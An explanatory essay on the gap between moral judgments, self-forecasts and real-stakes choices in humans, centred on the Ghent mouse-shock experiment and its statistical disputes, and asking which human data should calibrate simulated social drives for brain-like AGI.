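# Moral Judgment and Moral Behavior in Humans: The Gap Between Them, and Which Should Be the Standard for Artificial Social Drives

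## Judgments, forecasts and choices: what is being compared

Moral psychology studies how people tell right from wrong and how they behave. Much of its evidence comes from imagined situations, since ethics boards would not let researchers put people in mortal danger to study moral choices. But what people say about an imagined situation can differ from what they do in a real one. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked 83 students to imagine a machine about to give a very painful shock to a cage of five mice, and to say whether they would press a button to send the shock to a cage holding a single mouse instead. Of these students, 66% said they would. Another 192 students stood in front of actual cages with a timer running, and 84% of them pressed the button.

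Psychologists speak of a judgment-behavior gap in such cases. The phrase covers several different comparisons, and the mouse experiment shows how easily they are confused. Students who were asked "Would you press the button?" had to predict what they would do, not judge whether it was right. A student could have thought pressing the button was wrong and still expected to do it.

### Four things under one name

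A moral judgment is a verdict on whether an act is right, wrong or permissible, whoever performs it. A forecast is a statement of what someone would do in a described situation, and it matters whether that person is the speaker or someone else. A real-stakes choice is one that the chooser believes will affect money, pain or someone's welfare, even if it does not. In the Ghent experiment, the machine never shocked a mouse, but the students had to act as though it might.

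Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli (2013), in *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?*, arranged for diners who paid in cash to receive 10 or 40 shekels (about $3 or $12) too much change, and 64 of 192 returned it. Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021), in *A field experiment on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment in two restaurants in the Czech city of Brno, where 153 of 219 customers returned the money. Most of these people made a choice with real money at stake, without knowing that anyone was watching. Some may not have noticed the extra money and so made no choice. Procházka and colleagues excluded two customers who never looked at their change, and doubt that inattention explains many of the other cases in which customers kept the money.

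Now suppose a Brno diner had filled in a survey the week before. She wrote that it is wrong for anyone to keep extra change, but that she would probably keep 20 crowns (less than a euro) herself if the waiter was busy. She guessed that nine in ten other people would do the same. When the waiter then gave her too much change, she returned it, because she ate there every Friday and the waiter knew her.

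Her four answers differ without contradicting one another. She can condemn an act and think herself capable of it, because a verdict is not a prediction. Her guess about other people was badly wrong, since 38% of the Brno customers kept the smaller sum. Her forecast of her own conduct was also wrong, but she behaved better than she predicted. Had she kept the coin, her forecast would have been correct and she would have broken her own rule. Because removing one mismatch can create another, a researcher who reports "a gap between judgment and behavior" has to specify which two of the four disagreed.

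People's moral judgments can differ from their forecasts of what they would do. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas on paper, most of them about sacrificing a few people to save more. After each one the students answered two questions, "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" On average they called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so some of them expected to do what they had just called unacceptable. The students' relation to the victim affected their forecasts more than their judgments. When the victim was a stranger, 50% approved and 58% said they would act. When it was a parent, sibling or child, 38% approved and 30% said they would act. The answers differed even though neither had consequences for the students and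 they gave the two in immediate succession, when a wish to look consistent should have made them more alike.

*Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes a study in which people said they would be more likely to sacrifice one brother to save five other brothers than one stranger to save five other strangers, yet rated the two acts as equally wrong.

People's forecasts of themselves and of others also differ systematically. People typically think they are more likely than their peers to do something selfless or generous, which is the starting point of Epley and Dunning (2000), *Feeling "holier than thou"*. Most people cannot be more generous than the typical person, so one of the forecasts must be wrong, but this finding doesn't show which. An article in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that people predict their peers more accurately than themselves.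 According to Jarrett (2012), in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own*, Emily Balcetis and David Dunning found that people allow for the pressure of a situation when they predict others but not when they predict themselves. A survey that asks "What would most people do?" may therefore predict behavior better than one that asks the same people "What would you do?"

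### The trolley problem

Much of the research on these gaps uses the sacrificial dilemma, a choice between allowing harm to several people and actively harming fewer. The standard example is the trolley problem, borrowed from philosophy, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of turning the switch and most disapprove of pushing the man, as Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) note in *Virtual Morality*.

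One person dies and five live in both versions, so the number of deaths cannot explain why the answers differ. At the switch, the bystander redirects an existing threat, and the worker's death is a side effect. On the bridge, the bystander has to push the man by hand, and the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley.

The consequentialist option is the act that leaves the least total harm, named after the view that outcomes decide what is right. Many psychologists call it "utilitarian" instead. The deontological option is to refuse to cause the harm oneself, even if more harm follows, and is named after the view that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. In the mouse experiment, pressing the button was the consequentialist option. These terms describe options rather than people, since someone who turns the switch may have no theory of ethics and may refuse to push.

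Sacrificial dilemmas dominate the field, but they are an unusual sample of moral situations. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call a dilemma "genuine" only when strong moral reasons count against every option and it is fitting to feel torn. One of their examples is a mother hiding from soldiers with other villagers, who must smother her crying baby or give everyone away. They warn against treating trolley cases as typical of all dilemmas, and point out that most of the research concerns judgments about hypothetical situations, which is different from facing one.

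By their definition, the extra change is not a dilemma, because the diner knows what she ought to do and has a small, self-interested reason not to do it. A gap between what people say and what they do may therefore mean different things in the two settings. If a diner condemns keeping the money and then keeps it, temptation is the obvious explanation. If a student says she would leave the mice alone and then presses the button, it is much less clear that she gave in to anything, because she had a moral reason for either choice.

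### Social drives for artificial agents

The same comparison matters to some researchers who want to give machines human-like social motives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies how to make "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Such a future system would have broad abilities and learn by methods similar to the brain's. In his account, the cortex and several other brain regions learn nearly everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a fixed genetic program of innate drives, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. These drives play the role of the reward function in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn reward. A social drive is an innate source of reward or aversion that concerns other people, such as discomfort at another's pain or pleasure at another's approval.

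*Two Paths Forward* (2022), the twelfth post in Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI, describes two broad routes to a safe system of this kind. Engineers could try to set the system's goals directly. Or they could work out the innate drives behind human moral and social intuitions and install an edited version, with schadenfreude and the lust for power weakened and compassion perhaps strengthened beyond the human range. Byrnes is somewhat more hopeful about the second route, partly because nature offers no example of the first, whereas human drives do at least sometimes lead to altruism. He argues that upbringing alone would not be enough, because experience needs the right innate drives to work on. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and it tends to end badly.

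So somebody has to find out what the drives are. In his concluding post, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes gives this project five stars out of five. He complains that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none directly about what its reward function is.

An answer would be a candidate specification, meaning a proposed description of a social drive that is exact enough to program into a simulated agent. Byrnes calls this "legible pseudocode", a program in readable outline, and wants it to fit human behavior, evolution and neuroscience. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) gives a worked example called the compassion / spite circuit, which has four parts.

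- A flag, *g*, switches on when the agent is thinking about another person.
- A signal, *p*, registers how that person seems to feel, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. The brain gets it from a predictor that it trained on its own feelings and now briefly applies to someone else's.
- A setting, *f*, runs from friend (positive) to enemy (negative).
- A level of bodily arousal, *a*, rises with how much the encounter seems to matter.

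In symbols, the simplest reading of the proposal is

reward = *g* × *a* × *f* × *p*

If a friend (*f* = 1) is in pain (*p* = −1) during an important encounter (*a* = 2) and the flag is on (*g* = 1), the reward is −2, so the agent has a motive to end the pain. If the sufferer is an enemy (*f* = −1), the agent gets a reward of +2 for the same pain, which is spite.

Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, observes that a person can escape the bad feeling about a friend's suffering by helping, but also by looking away, or by coming to regard the friend as an enemy or as unimportant. He also thinks that the drive behind this feeling is a large part of why some moral principles feel right when people reflect on them. On his theory, a single drive contributes to both the judgment that suffering ought to stop and the habit of avoiding people who suffer. Judgments and conduct would both be evidence about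 the drive, and that evidence could conflict.

Byrnes describes the particular circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". So far he has checked them largely against everyday experience. For instance, he once held that people crave admiration from others in proportion to how much they admire them, but later decided that the craving depends on the importance of the encounter, which fits ordinary life better. Everyday experience is a sensible source of hypotheses, but it gives little help in choosing between two that both sound right.

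A stricter check is to run the specification in a simulated agent. A programmer writes the formula into the agent's reward function, alongside simpler drives such as hunger, and places the agent in a small artificial world with food, dangers and other agents. The agent learns by trial and error. The programmer then records whether it gives up food for a hungry neighbor, how much it gives, whether it treats friends and enemies differently, and whether it has learned to walk away.

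Three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg began this kind of work in 2022, in answer to Byrnes's call. Their announcement, *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*, describes a toy world with a simple learning agent and lists more than 60 candidate instincts to try. By early 2024, according to the *aintelope project update*, the group had a simulated savanna and was working on agents with several instincts at once, mostly on volunteer time. The founders hoped that, in the ideal case, their agents would "show behavior consistent with having values like altruism or honesty". This target is loose, because an agent that shares its food once in a hundred meetings and one that starves itself for strangers both behave consistently with some degree of altruism.

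A more precise target requires human data. Suppose a simulated agent receives too much food by mistake and returns the surplus in 70 trials out of 100. That rate matches the diners in Brno and is about twice the rate that Azar and colleagues found in Israel. If the programmer aims to match people's verdicts instead, and nearly everyone in a survey calls keeping the surplus wrong, then 70 is too low. The programmer can usually adjust the strength of the drive until the rate matches the chosen figure, which in a simulated version of the mouse experiment could be 66% or 84%. The choice of human data therefore helps decide which version of the specification is kept, as well as how the finished version is graded.

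A good match would not prove such a system safe, and Byrnes does not suppose that it would. A real AGI would have a different life from any human's and perhaps far more computing power, and its designers would probably have reproduced only part of the human circuitry. He concludes that they could not assume the machine would behave as people do, and would need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Comparison with human data only tests whether a specification describes a human drive, before anyone edits the specification or builds on it.

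To check a simulated social drive, the designer must choose reference data, the human measurements to compare with the simulated agent's output. Verdicts, forecasts and real-stakes choices are all available, in very different quantities, and they do not always agree. Should the designer use what people say is right, what they do, or both?

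## Two meanings of "predicts poorly": shifted averages and unpredictable individuals

Psychologists who report that answers to imagined dilemmas predict behavior poorly may mean either of two things. One is an average shift, the difference between the share of people who say they would do something and the share who do it, such as the gap between 66% and 84% in the mouse experiment. The other is poor individual prediction, meaning that a person's answers do little to predict whether that person is more likely than others to act. Bostyn et al. also concluded that students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press.

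A shifted average and unpredictable individuals can each occur without the other. Nearly every child solves more reasoning problems at nine than at eight, but the children's order hardly changes. *Beyond Stability* (Asendorpf, 1992) cites a study in which IQ scores taken a year apart at that age correlated at 0.90. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, and it stays the same if everyone's score rises by ten points.

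### The same shift, with and without prediction

The 66% and the 84% came from separate groups of students, so they cannot show whether any one student's forecast matched what that student did. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who each make a forecast and then face the cages, 66 say they would press and 84 do. In case A, all 66 press, along with 18 of the other 34. In case B, 55 of the 66 press, along with 29 of the other 34.

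| | Said yes, pressed (*a*) | Said yes, did not press (*b*) | Said no, pressed (*c*) | Said no, did not press (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 66 | 0 | 18 | 16 |
| Case B | 55 | 11 | 29 | 5 |

The average shift is 18 points in both cases. In case A the forecasts are informative, since all 16 people who left the mice alone had predicted they would. In case B they are nearly uninformative, because 83% of those who said they would press did so, as did 85% of those who said they would not.

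The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, measures this difference. Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, gives the formula:

phi = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

For case A, phi is (66 × 16 − 0 × 18) / √(66 × 34 × 84 × 16) = 1,056 / 1,737 = 0.61. For case B, the numerator is 55 × 5 − 11 × 29 = −44, and phi is −0.03. With the same totals, phi would be −0.31 if all 34 people who said no pressed, along with 50 of the 66 who said yes.

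A survey can also get the average exactly right while barely predicting what individuals will do. Suppose that 66 of 100 people say they would press and 66 do press, but 44 of those who press had said yes and 22 had said no. The average does not shift, but the correlation between answers and actions (phi) is 0.02.

### Why phi stops at 0.61

A phi of 0.61 is the highest these totals allow, though it looks middling. The totals fix the denominator of phi at 1,737, so only the numerator, *ad* − *bc*, can change. Suppose one person who said yes and did not press had pressed instead, and one who said no and pressed had not. The totals would still be 66 and 84, but *a* and *d* would each rise by one and *b* and *c* would each fall by one. This would raise *ad* − *bc* by *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, which is 100, and so raise phi by about 0.06. Starting from case B, this swap can be made 11 times, until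 nobody is left who said yes and did not press, which is case A.

Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, gives the ceiling for any pair of totals. If *p* is the smaller share and *P* the larger, it simplifies to

highest phi = √[*p*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *p*))]

With shares of 0.66 and 0.84, the highest possible phi is 0.61. Phi can reach 1 only when the two shares are equal, so a shift in the average limits phi but does not determine its value below that limit.

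Some researchers therefore divide phi by its ceiling, which gives case A a perfect score of 1. Warrens points out that this suits some purposes and not others. If everyone who passes a hard test item also passes an easy one, it makes sense to call the relation perfect. But if two doctors diagnose the same patients and one finds the disease more often, a perfect score would hide their disagreement. For forecasts, the choice depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know which people are readiest to press can treat case A as perfect, but one who wants to know whether people foresee their own conduct cannot, because 18 of them predicted wrongly.

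### Why one act is hard to predict

Case B could arise even among people with settled moral dispositions, because a single button press is a noisy measure of those dispositions. Whether someone presses depends partly on character and partly on mood, distraction and whatever crosses their mind before the timer runs out.

Reliability expresses how noisy a measure is. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard definition:

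reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Reliability is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. True variance is how much people really differ from one another, and error variance is the random variation in measuring each of them. Reliability equals the correlation between two measurements of the same people. The same amount of error lowers reliability more when people differ less. With an error variance of 30, reliability is 0.87 if the true variance is 200, and 0.14 if it is 5.

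A situation that affects nearly everyone in the same way is therefore a poor way to rank individuals, however dependable its average effect. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven standard laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The mismatch slows people down, and every attempt in a large replication project reproduced this effect. But the reliability of the tasks averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for an impulsiveness questionnaire the same students filled in. Experimenters favor tasks that people react to in similar ways, which leaves little difference between people to measure.

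Risk-taking shows a similar pattern. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* (2018) discusses research on about 1,500 people in which behavioral tasks gave less repeatable scores than questionnaires and were less closely related to how often people took risks in daily life. People reported those risks themselves, which gave the questionnaires an advantage, but the result is still evidence against assuming that observed behavior is always the better measure.

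Unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker than they are. Hedge and colleagues set out a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test × reliability of behavior)

Suppose a moral questionnaire correlates at 0.15 with one real-stakes choice, and the reliability is 0.86 for the questionnaire and 0.30 for the choice. To correct for measurement error, we divide 0.15 by the square root of 0.86 × 0.30 (0.51), which gives about 0.30. The underlying relation would then be about twice as strong as the raw correlation.

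The reliability of 0.30 for the choice is an assumption, and the corrected correlation depends heavily on it. A reliability of 0.60 would give a corrected correlation of 0.21, and one of 0.10 would give 0.51. Assuming a low enough reliability can therefore make a weak correlation look substantial. Hedge and colleagues caution that the corrected correlation is only an estimate, and that it always exceeds the raw one when the measures are imperfect. In their own data, the correction raised the correlation between two tests of holding back a response from 0.52 to 0.90.

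To estimate the reliability of a moral choice, researchers need the same person to face it twice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants decided twice whether to let two people receive painful shocks or to shock a third person instead. About a third of them switched. If participants had split evenly between the two options in both rounds, that rate of switching would mean a correlation of 0.33 between the rounds, close to the assumed 0.30. But most of those who switched did so to spread the harm more fairly. Someone who consistently follows a principle of fairness may choose differently the second time because of it, so not all of this switching should count as noise.

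### Adding up acts

The argument about single acts goes back to the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave roughly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and recorded what they did. A child who cheated on one test was only a little more likely than others to cheat on a different one; the average correlation between tests was about 0.23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was largely a set of habits tied to particular situations, not a general trait. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel made a similar case about personality as a whole and reported that questionnaires seldom correlated above 0.30 with behavior in a given situation.

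Seymour Epstein answered in 1980 that single items of behavior tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. He recommended aggregation, which means adding up or averaging behavior over many occasions or situations. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, compares this to students measuring a distance by laying meter sticks end to end. They place some sticks too close together and others too far apart, but over many sticks the errors tend to cancel out.

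By a standard formula, if each act has reliability *r*, the total of *k* acts has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With Hartshorne and May's 0.23, the total over ten tests has a reliability of 0.75. The low correlations that seemed to disprove a trait of honesty are therefore compatible with a fairly dependable overall score for each child.

The gain also affects how many people a study needs. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The figures below continue the moral questionnaire example, with a true correlation of 0.30.

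| Acts observed per person | Reliability of the total | Expected correlation with the questionnaire | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | about 340 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.23 | about 150 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.25 | about 120 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.26 | about 110 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few acts. The correlation cannot exceed 0.28 no matter how many acts the researcher adds, because the questionnaire is imperfect too.

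All of this assumes that the acts express the same disposition, which Mischel did not grant. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) describes his position as holding that behavior is substantially stable over time but not very consistent from one situation to another. Giving a diner ten chances to return extra change in the same restaurant might reveal a dependable habit about restaurant bills but little about what the diner would do with mice. Epstein also warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even lower reliability.

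Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concluded that both sides of the debate were right. Traits only weakly predict what someone does at a given moment, but they predict that person's typical conduct over long stretches very well. The same now seems to hold for morality. *Moralometers* (2025) cites growing evidence that people differ in stable ways in their moral values and behavior.

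Judgments are also more stable when aggregated. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) reports that people's ratings of single dilemmas change, but their overall pattern of answers across a series of sacrificial dilemmas is quite stable over short periods. The changes did not come mainly from a few erratic participants. The overall pattern is probably stable because passing influences on single answers average out. A survey with one trolley question is therefore a less reliable measure of a person's judgments, just as an experiment with one button press is a less reliable measure of their behavior.

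### Odds ratios and misleading comparisons

Studies of yes-or-no acts often report an odds ratio instead of phi. The odds of pressing are the number of people who press divided by the number who do not. Suppose 60 of the 66 people who said yes press, and 24 of the 34 who said no. The odds are 60 / 6, or 10, for those who said yes and 24 / 10, or 2.4, for those who said no, so the odds ratio is 10 / 2.4, or about 4.2. A ratio of 1 means that what people said is unrelated to whether they press, and the ratio has no upper limit. In case A it is infinite, because everyone who said yes pressed.

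Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Here the odds ratio is 4.2, but people who said yes were only about 1.3 times as likely to press as the others (91% against 71%). Phi for the same numbers is 0.26. When the predictor is a scale, such as a questionnaire score, the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change with each step up the scale, so its size depends on how large a step the researcher chose.

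By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A study with little power will often produce a non-significant result even when the effect is real. If the true correlation between a questionnaire and the choice were 0.15, a study of 192 people, the number who faced the cages in Ghent, would find a significant result only a little more than half the time. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire predicts nothing.

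Comparing two results by their significance is a worse mistake. Suppose that a questionnaire correlates at 0.25 with the forecasts of 100 people and at 0.12 with the real-stakes choices of another 100. Only the first correlation is significant, but this does not show that the questionnaire predicts forecasts and not conduct. The uncertainty in each correlation is about 0.10, so the uncertainty in the difference between them is about 0.14, which is larger than the difference of 0.13. The statistician Andrew Gelman described this error in a 2005 blog post, *the difference*, after seeing a political scientist and a psychologist make it within a couple of weeks.

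The error can mislead even when the two results look very far apart. In another post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a *p*-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which they would call very strong evidence. (A *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as strong.) Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two identical experiments more than a quarter of the time. Researchers who claim that forecasts differ from conduct therefore have to test that difference directly. Two psychologists later objected that the researchers behind the mouse experiment had not done so.

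### Matching a population or matching its members

For a designer who wants simulated agents to behave as people do on average, the average shift matters most, however well the forecasts rank individuals. Noise in single acts does little harm here, because averaging over many participants gives a stable group mean even when each person's score is unreliable, as *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) notes. But noise does make differences between groups harder to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) points out that it widens the spread of scores within each group, so a real difference between, say, two countries looks smaller relative to that spread.

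Individual prediction matters to a designer who wants agents to differ from one another as people do. An agent with a stronger compassion drive might answer a questionnaire more compassionately and also give up more food for a neighbor, and the designer would want this link to be about as strong as it is in humans. A uniform shift would matter little, since it would leave the order of the agents unchanged. With data like those in case B, the designer would have no link to reproduce.

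The share of people who press also doesn't show how individuals differ. A rate of 84% could come from 100 agents who each press 84% of the time, or from 84 who always press and 16 who never do. If each agent chooses once, the two populations look the same. If each chooses twice, about 27 agents in the first population will switch and none in the second will. A designer who cares about the difference therefore needs reference data in which the same people chose more than once.

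## Shocking one mouse to spare five: the experiment, the dispute and the replication

The mouse experiment is the best-known evidence that answers to imagined dilemmas predict conduct poorly. Bostyn et al. reported that the average choice differed between the imagined and real versions, and that a student's answers to moral dilemmas did not predict what that student did at the cages. The evidence for the first finding is much stronger, and most of the dispute that followed was about the second.

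### What the students did

The Ghent researchers could recruit about 300 students for course credit and wanted about 200 of them to face real mice. These students began with an online questionnaire containing ten sacrificial dilemmas. For each dilemma, they rated how morally appropriate the consequentialist option was, from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate), and then rated the deontological option separately. They also filled in scales for concern for others, perspective taking, moral identity, enjoyment of difficult thinking, empathy with animals, and primary psychopathy (a callous, self-serving outlook).

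One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone. An experimenter explained that the student would make a real ethical decision and could stop at any point without losing credit. The experimenter also said that the study was not about obedience. The researchers included this statement because they expected students to know Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people followed a researcher's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The electroshock machine and the two cages were in the room, and the student had 20 seconds to press the button before the five mice received a very painful but nonlethal shock. The experimenter started the timer at once and stayed in the background.

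When the timer reached zero, nothing happened. A different experimenter led the student to another room, explained the study, and asked how much they had doubted their decision, how uncomfortable it had made them, and how sure they had been that no shock would come.

Of the 208 students who filled in the questionnaire, 15 never came to the laboratory and one withdrew after seeing the equipment, which left 192. The other 83 students in the pool rated the same ten dilemmas but did not fill in the personality scales. They then read a description of the cages and said whether they would press the button.

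The experiment therefore collected moral judgments, forecasts and real-stakes choices, but not all from the same people or about the same situation.

| | 192 students at the cages | 83 students who imagined them |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments of ten other dilemmas | yes | yes |
| Delay before the mouse dilemma | 1–2 weeks | none |
| Forecast ("Would you press?") | no | yes |
| Real-stakes choice | yes | no |
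| Refused to press | 16% | 34% |

The average shift is the difference between some students' forecasts and other students' choices. The test of individual prediction examines whether a student's verdicts on runaway trolleys and similar cases predict that same student's choice about the mice.

### The shift in the average

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 16% and 34% (*p* = .017). With groups of this size, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 points.

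The Association for Psychological Science's press release *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reported that students who imagined the dilemma were twice as likely to choose the passive option as students at the cages. Equivalently, students at the cages were 1.3 times as likely to press the button, which makes the difference sound smaller.

The result surprised the researchers because it went against the leading theory. The dual-process theory, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, holds that people reach consequentialist verdicts mainly by deliberate reasoning and deontological ones mainly by quick emotional reaction. A live mouse should stir more emotion than a sentence about a mouse, so more students should have refused to give the shock in the real experiment than in the hypothetical version, but fewer did.

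But the two groups differed in more than the presence of mice. The students who imagined the cages had no clock running and no experimenter in the room. They had also just rated ten dilemmas, most of which involved harming someone in a direct, personal way, and this may have made them more reluctant to cause harm. The students at the cages had rated the same dilemmas at least a week earlier.

### The missing link

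Among the 83 students who imagined the cages, each extra point of approval for consequentialist options was associated with 2.14 times the odds of saying they would shock the one mouse (*p* = .03). Among the 192 who faced real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35 (*p* = .41), not significantly different from 1 (no link). Bostyn et al. concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

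The odds ratio of 1.35 is an imprecise estimate. Its natural logarithm is 0.30, and the reported test statistic (*z*), 0.83, is that logarithm divided by its standard error. The standard error is therefore about 0.36, which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.66 to 2.7. Because this interval includes both 1 and 2.14, the data are compatible with no link and with a link as strong as the one in the imagined version.

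The interval is so wide because few students refused. Only about 31 of the 192 (16%) did, so any comparison with the students who pressed relies on that small group.

Bostyn et al. also calculated a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favor of no link, meaning that the data were 5.61 times as probable if there was no link as if there was one. A Bayes factor is better than a *p*-value for supporting an absence, but it depends on how strong a link the researchers assume in advance that there might be. Bostyn et al. assumed a very broad range, with a 50% chance that a single point on the five-point scale would multiply or divide the odds of pressing by more than about seven. The observed multiplier of 1.35 looks like a poor fit for a hypothesis that expects such large effects.

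If we instead expect an odds ratio between about 0.4 and 2.7, which is more realistic given that the imagined version gave 2.14, the same data give a Bayes factor of about 1.4. That is hardly any evidence.

### What the dilemmas did predict

The students' answers to the ten dilemmas did predict some of their reactions at the cages. Each extra point of approval for consequentialist options went with 0.6 points less doubt about the decision and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales. Among the students who pressed, each extra point also went with pressing about 1.4 seconds sooner. These links were statistically clear and held over a delay of one to two weeks.

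So the questionnaire measured something that was still present when the students stood in front of the mice, but it predicted their discomfort and not their choice. The situation may have pushed nearly everyone toward the button, with their moral leanings affecting only how easily they got there. The choice may also have been too crude a measure to show how the students differed, since 84% of them made the same yes-or-no choice, whereas a rating from 1 to 7 can distinguish many degrees of discomfort.

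None of the personality scales predicted the choice either. This was unexpected because, on the ten dilemmas, approval of consequentialist options had correlated as usual with primary psychopathy (0.24) and enjoyment of difficult thinking (0.23). Students with more empathy for animals felt worse when facing the cages but were no more or less likely to press the button.

Bostyn et al. found no correlation between psychopathy and pressing the button, and took this as a sign that those who pressed did so from concern for the greater good and not from callousness. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a missing correlation. The Bayes factors for the personality scales ranged from 2.1 to 13.1 in favor of no link, and the low end of that range is weak support. The 83 students who only imagined the cages did not fill in these scales, so it is unknown whether the scales would have predicted their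 forecasts any better than they predicted the real choices.

### Half-believed shocks

On average, the students at the cages were 55% sure that no mouse would get a shock. This figure deserves more attention than it has had, because a choice has real stakes only if the chooser believes in them.

Pressing the button does less expected harm even if a student doubts that the shock is real. At a 45% chance of a real shock, pressing means an expected 0.45 shocked mice and doing nothing means 2.25, which is still one to five. But doubt makes pressing easier, because a student who would refuse if the shock were certain might press if it will probably never come. The students who only read about the cages were told that the shock would happen. Part of the 18-point shift may therefore come from doubt and not from the presence of live animals.

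The researchers had several answers to this worry. Only 12 students said they had been completely certain that no shock would come, and only 4 of them said they had not felt uncomfortable. Average discomfort was 5.34 out of 7, and 59 students chose the maximum. The results did not change when the researchers excluded the 12 or controlled for each student's degree of doubt.

These answers help only partly. Removing 12 firm skeptics still leaves a large group of half-believers, and a student might feel uncomfortable just because an experimenter is watching and a clock is running. But the 55% may overstate the doubt. The researchers asked about it after the timer had run out harmlessly, and people who know how something ended tend to remember having expected it.

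### Is the link at the cages really weaker?

*Psychological Science*, which had published the experiment, printed four commentaries and a reply from the Ghent researchers in 2019. Two psychologists at Tilburg University objected to the comparison of significance levels. They pooled the two groups and directly tested the difference between the odds ratios of 2.14 and 1.35, which was not significant (*p* = .32). In the pooled data, approval of consequentialist options did predict pressing, with an odds ratio of 1.68 (*p* = .03). The difference in averages remained significant (*p* = .03).

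They suggested that either the experiment was too small to settle the matter, or the best provisional guess is that judgments relate to imagined and real choices in about the same way. A Bayes factor of 3.47 gave moderate support to that guess.

The Ghent researchers accepted the statistical point but preferred the first reading. They compared the pooled analysis to taking a large trial that found no benefit from a new cancer drug and adding data from a few patients who had radiotherapy. The combined data would show an overall benefit and might show no significant difference between the treatments, but nobody should conclude that the drug works.

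The analogy is a good reason not to read the pooled 1.68 as a result about the cages. But it is persuasive only if the large trial was good evidence that the drug fails, and the interval from 0.66 to 2.7 makes the mouse experiment look more like an inconclusive trial. The researchers estimated that they had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as 2.14 at the cages. However, their own result implies a standard error of 0.36, and with that error such a link would have been statistically significant only a little more than half the time.

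They also calculated a second Bayes factor, 5.11, in favor of judgments being more closely related to imagined choices than to real ones. They divided this by 3.47 and described such a difference as about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. The calculation looks mistaken, because 5.11 is the result of comparing a difference in that direction with one in the opposite direction, not with no difference. On the same assumptions, the data favor no difference by about two to one. None of these numbers is strong evidence, and the Ghent researchers themselves wrote that neither Bayes factor was enough to resolve the issue.

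### One rating or two?

Two Harvard psychologists objected to how the researchers had scored the dilemmas. In most trolley research, people rate only the proposed sacrifice, weighing it against doing nothing. The Ghent students rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately, but the main analysis focused on their ratings of the sacrifice. The Harvard pair subtracted each student's rating of the refusal from the rating of the sacrifice to measure which option the student preferred and by how much.

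This score came closer to predicting the choice at the cages. The odds ratio was 1.56 (*p* = .077), or 1.62 (*p* = .063) after allowing for age and gender. The Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data were about equally probable with and without a link. The Harvard pair argued that a one-sided test was fair because they had predicted the direction of the effect. Such a test halves the *p*-values, bringing both below .05.

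The reply made some good points. A difference score loses information because a student who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as one who finds both abhorrent. The two ratings also varied by different amounts, which makes simply subtracting one from the other questionable. The ratings of refusal did not predict the imagined choice, so it would be odd to use them to predict the real one.

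The reply also called the subtraction superfluous, because the original analysis had already included both ratings. This argument is less convincing, because when two related ratings each hold part of the relevant information, testing them one at a time can miss a link that a combined score would detect. Neither rating alone can show whether the students' judgments predicted their choice. Still, the Harvard pair chose their score after the data were public, and a result that reaches significance only with a new score and a one-sided test is weak evidence.

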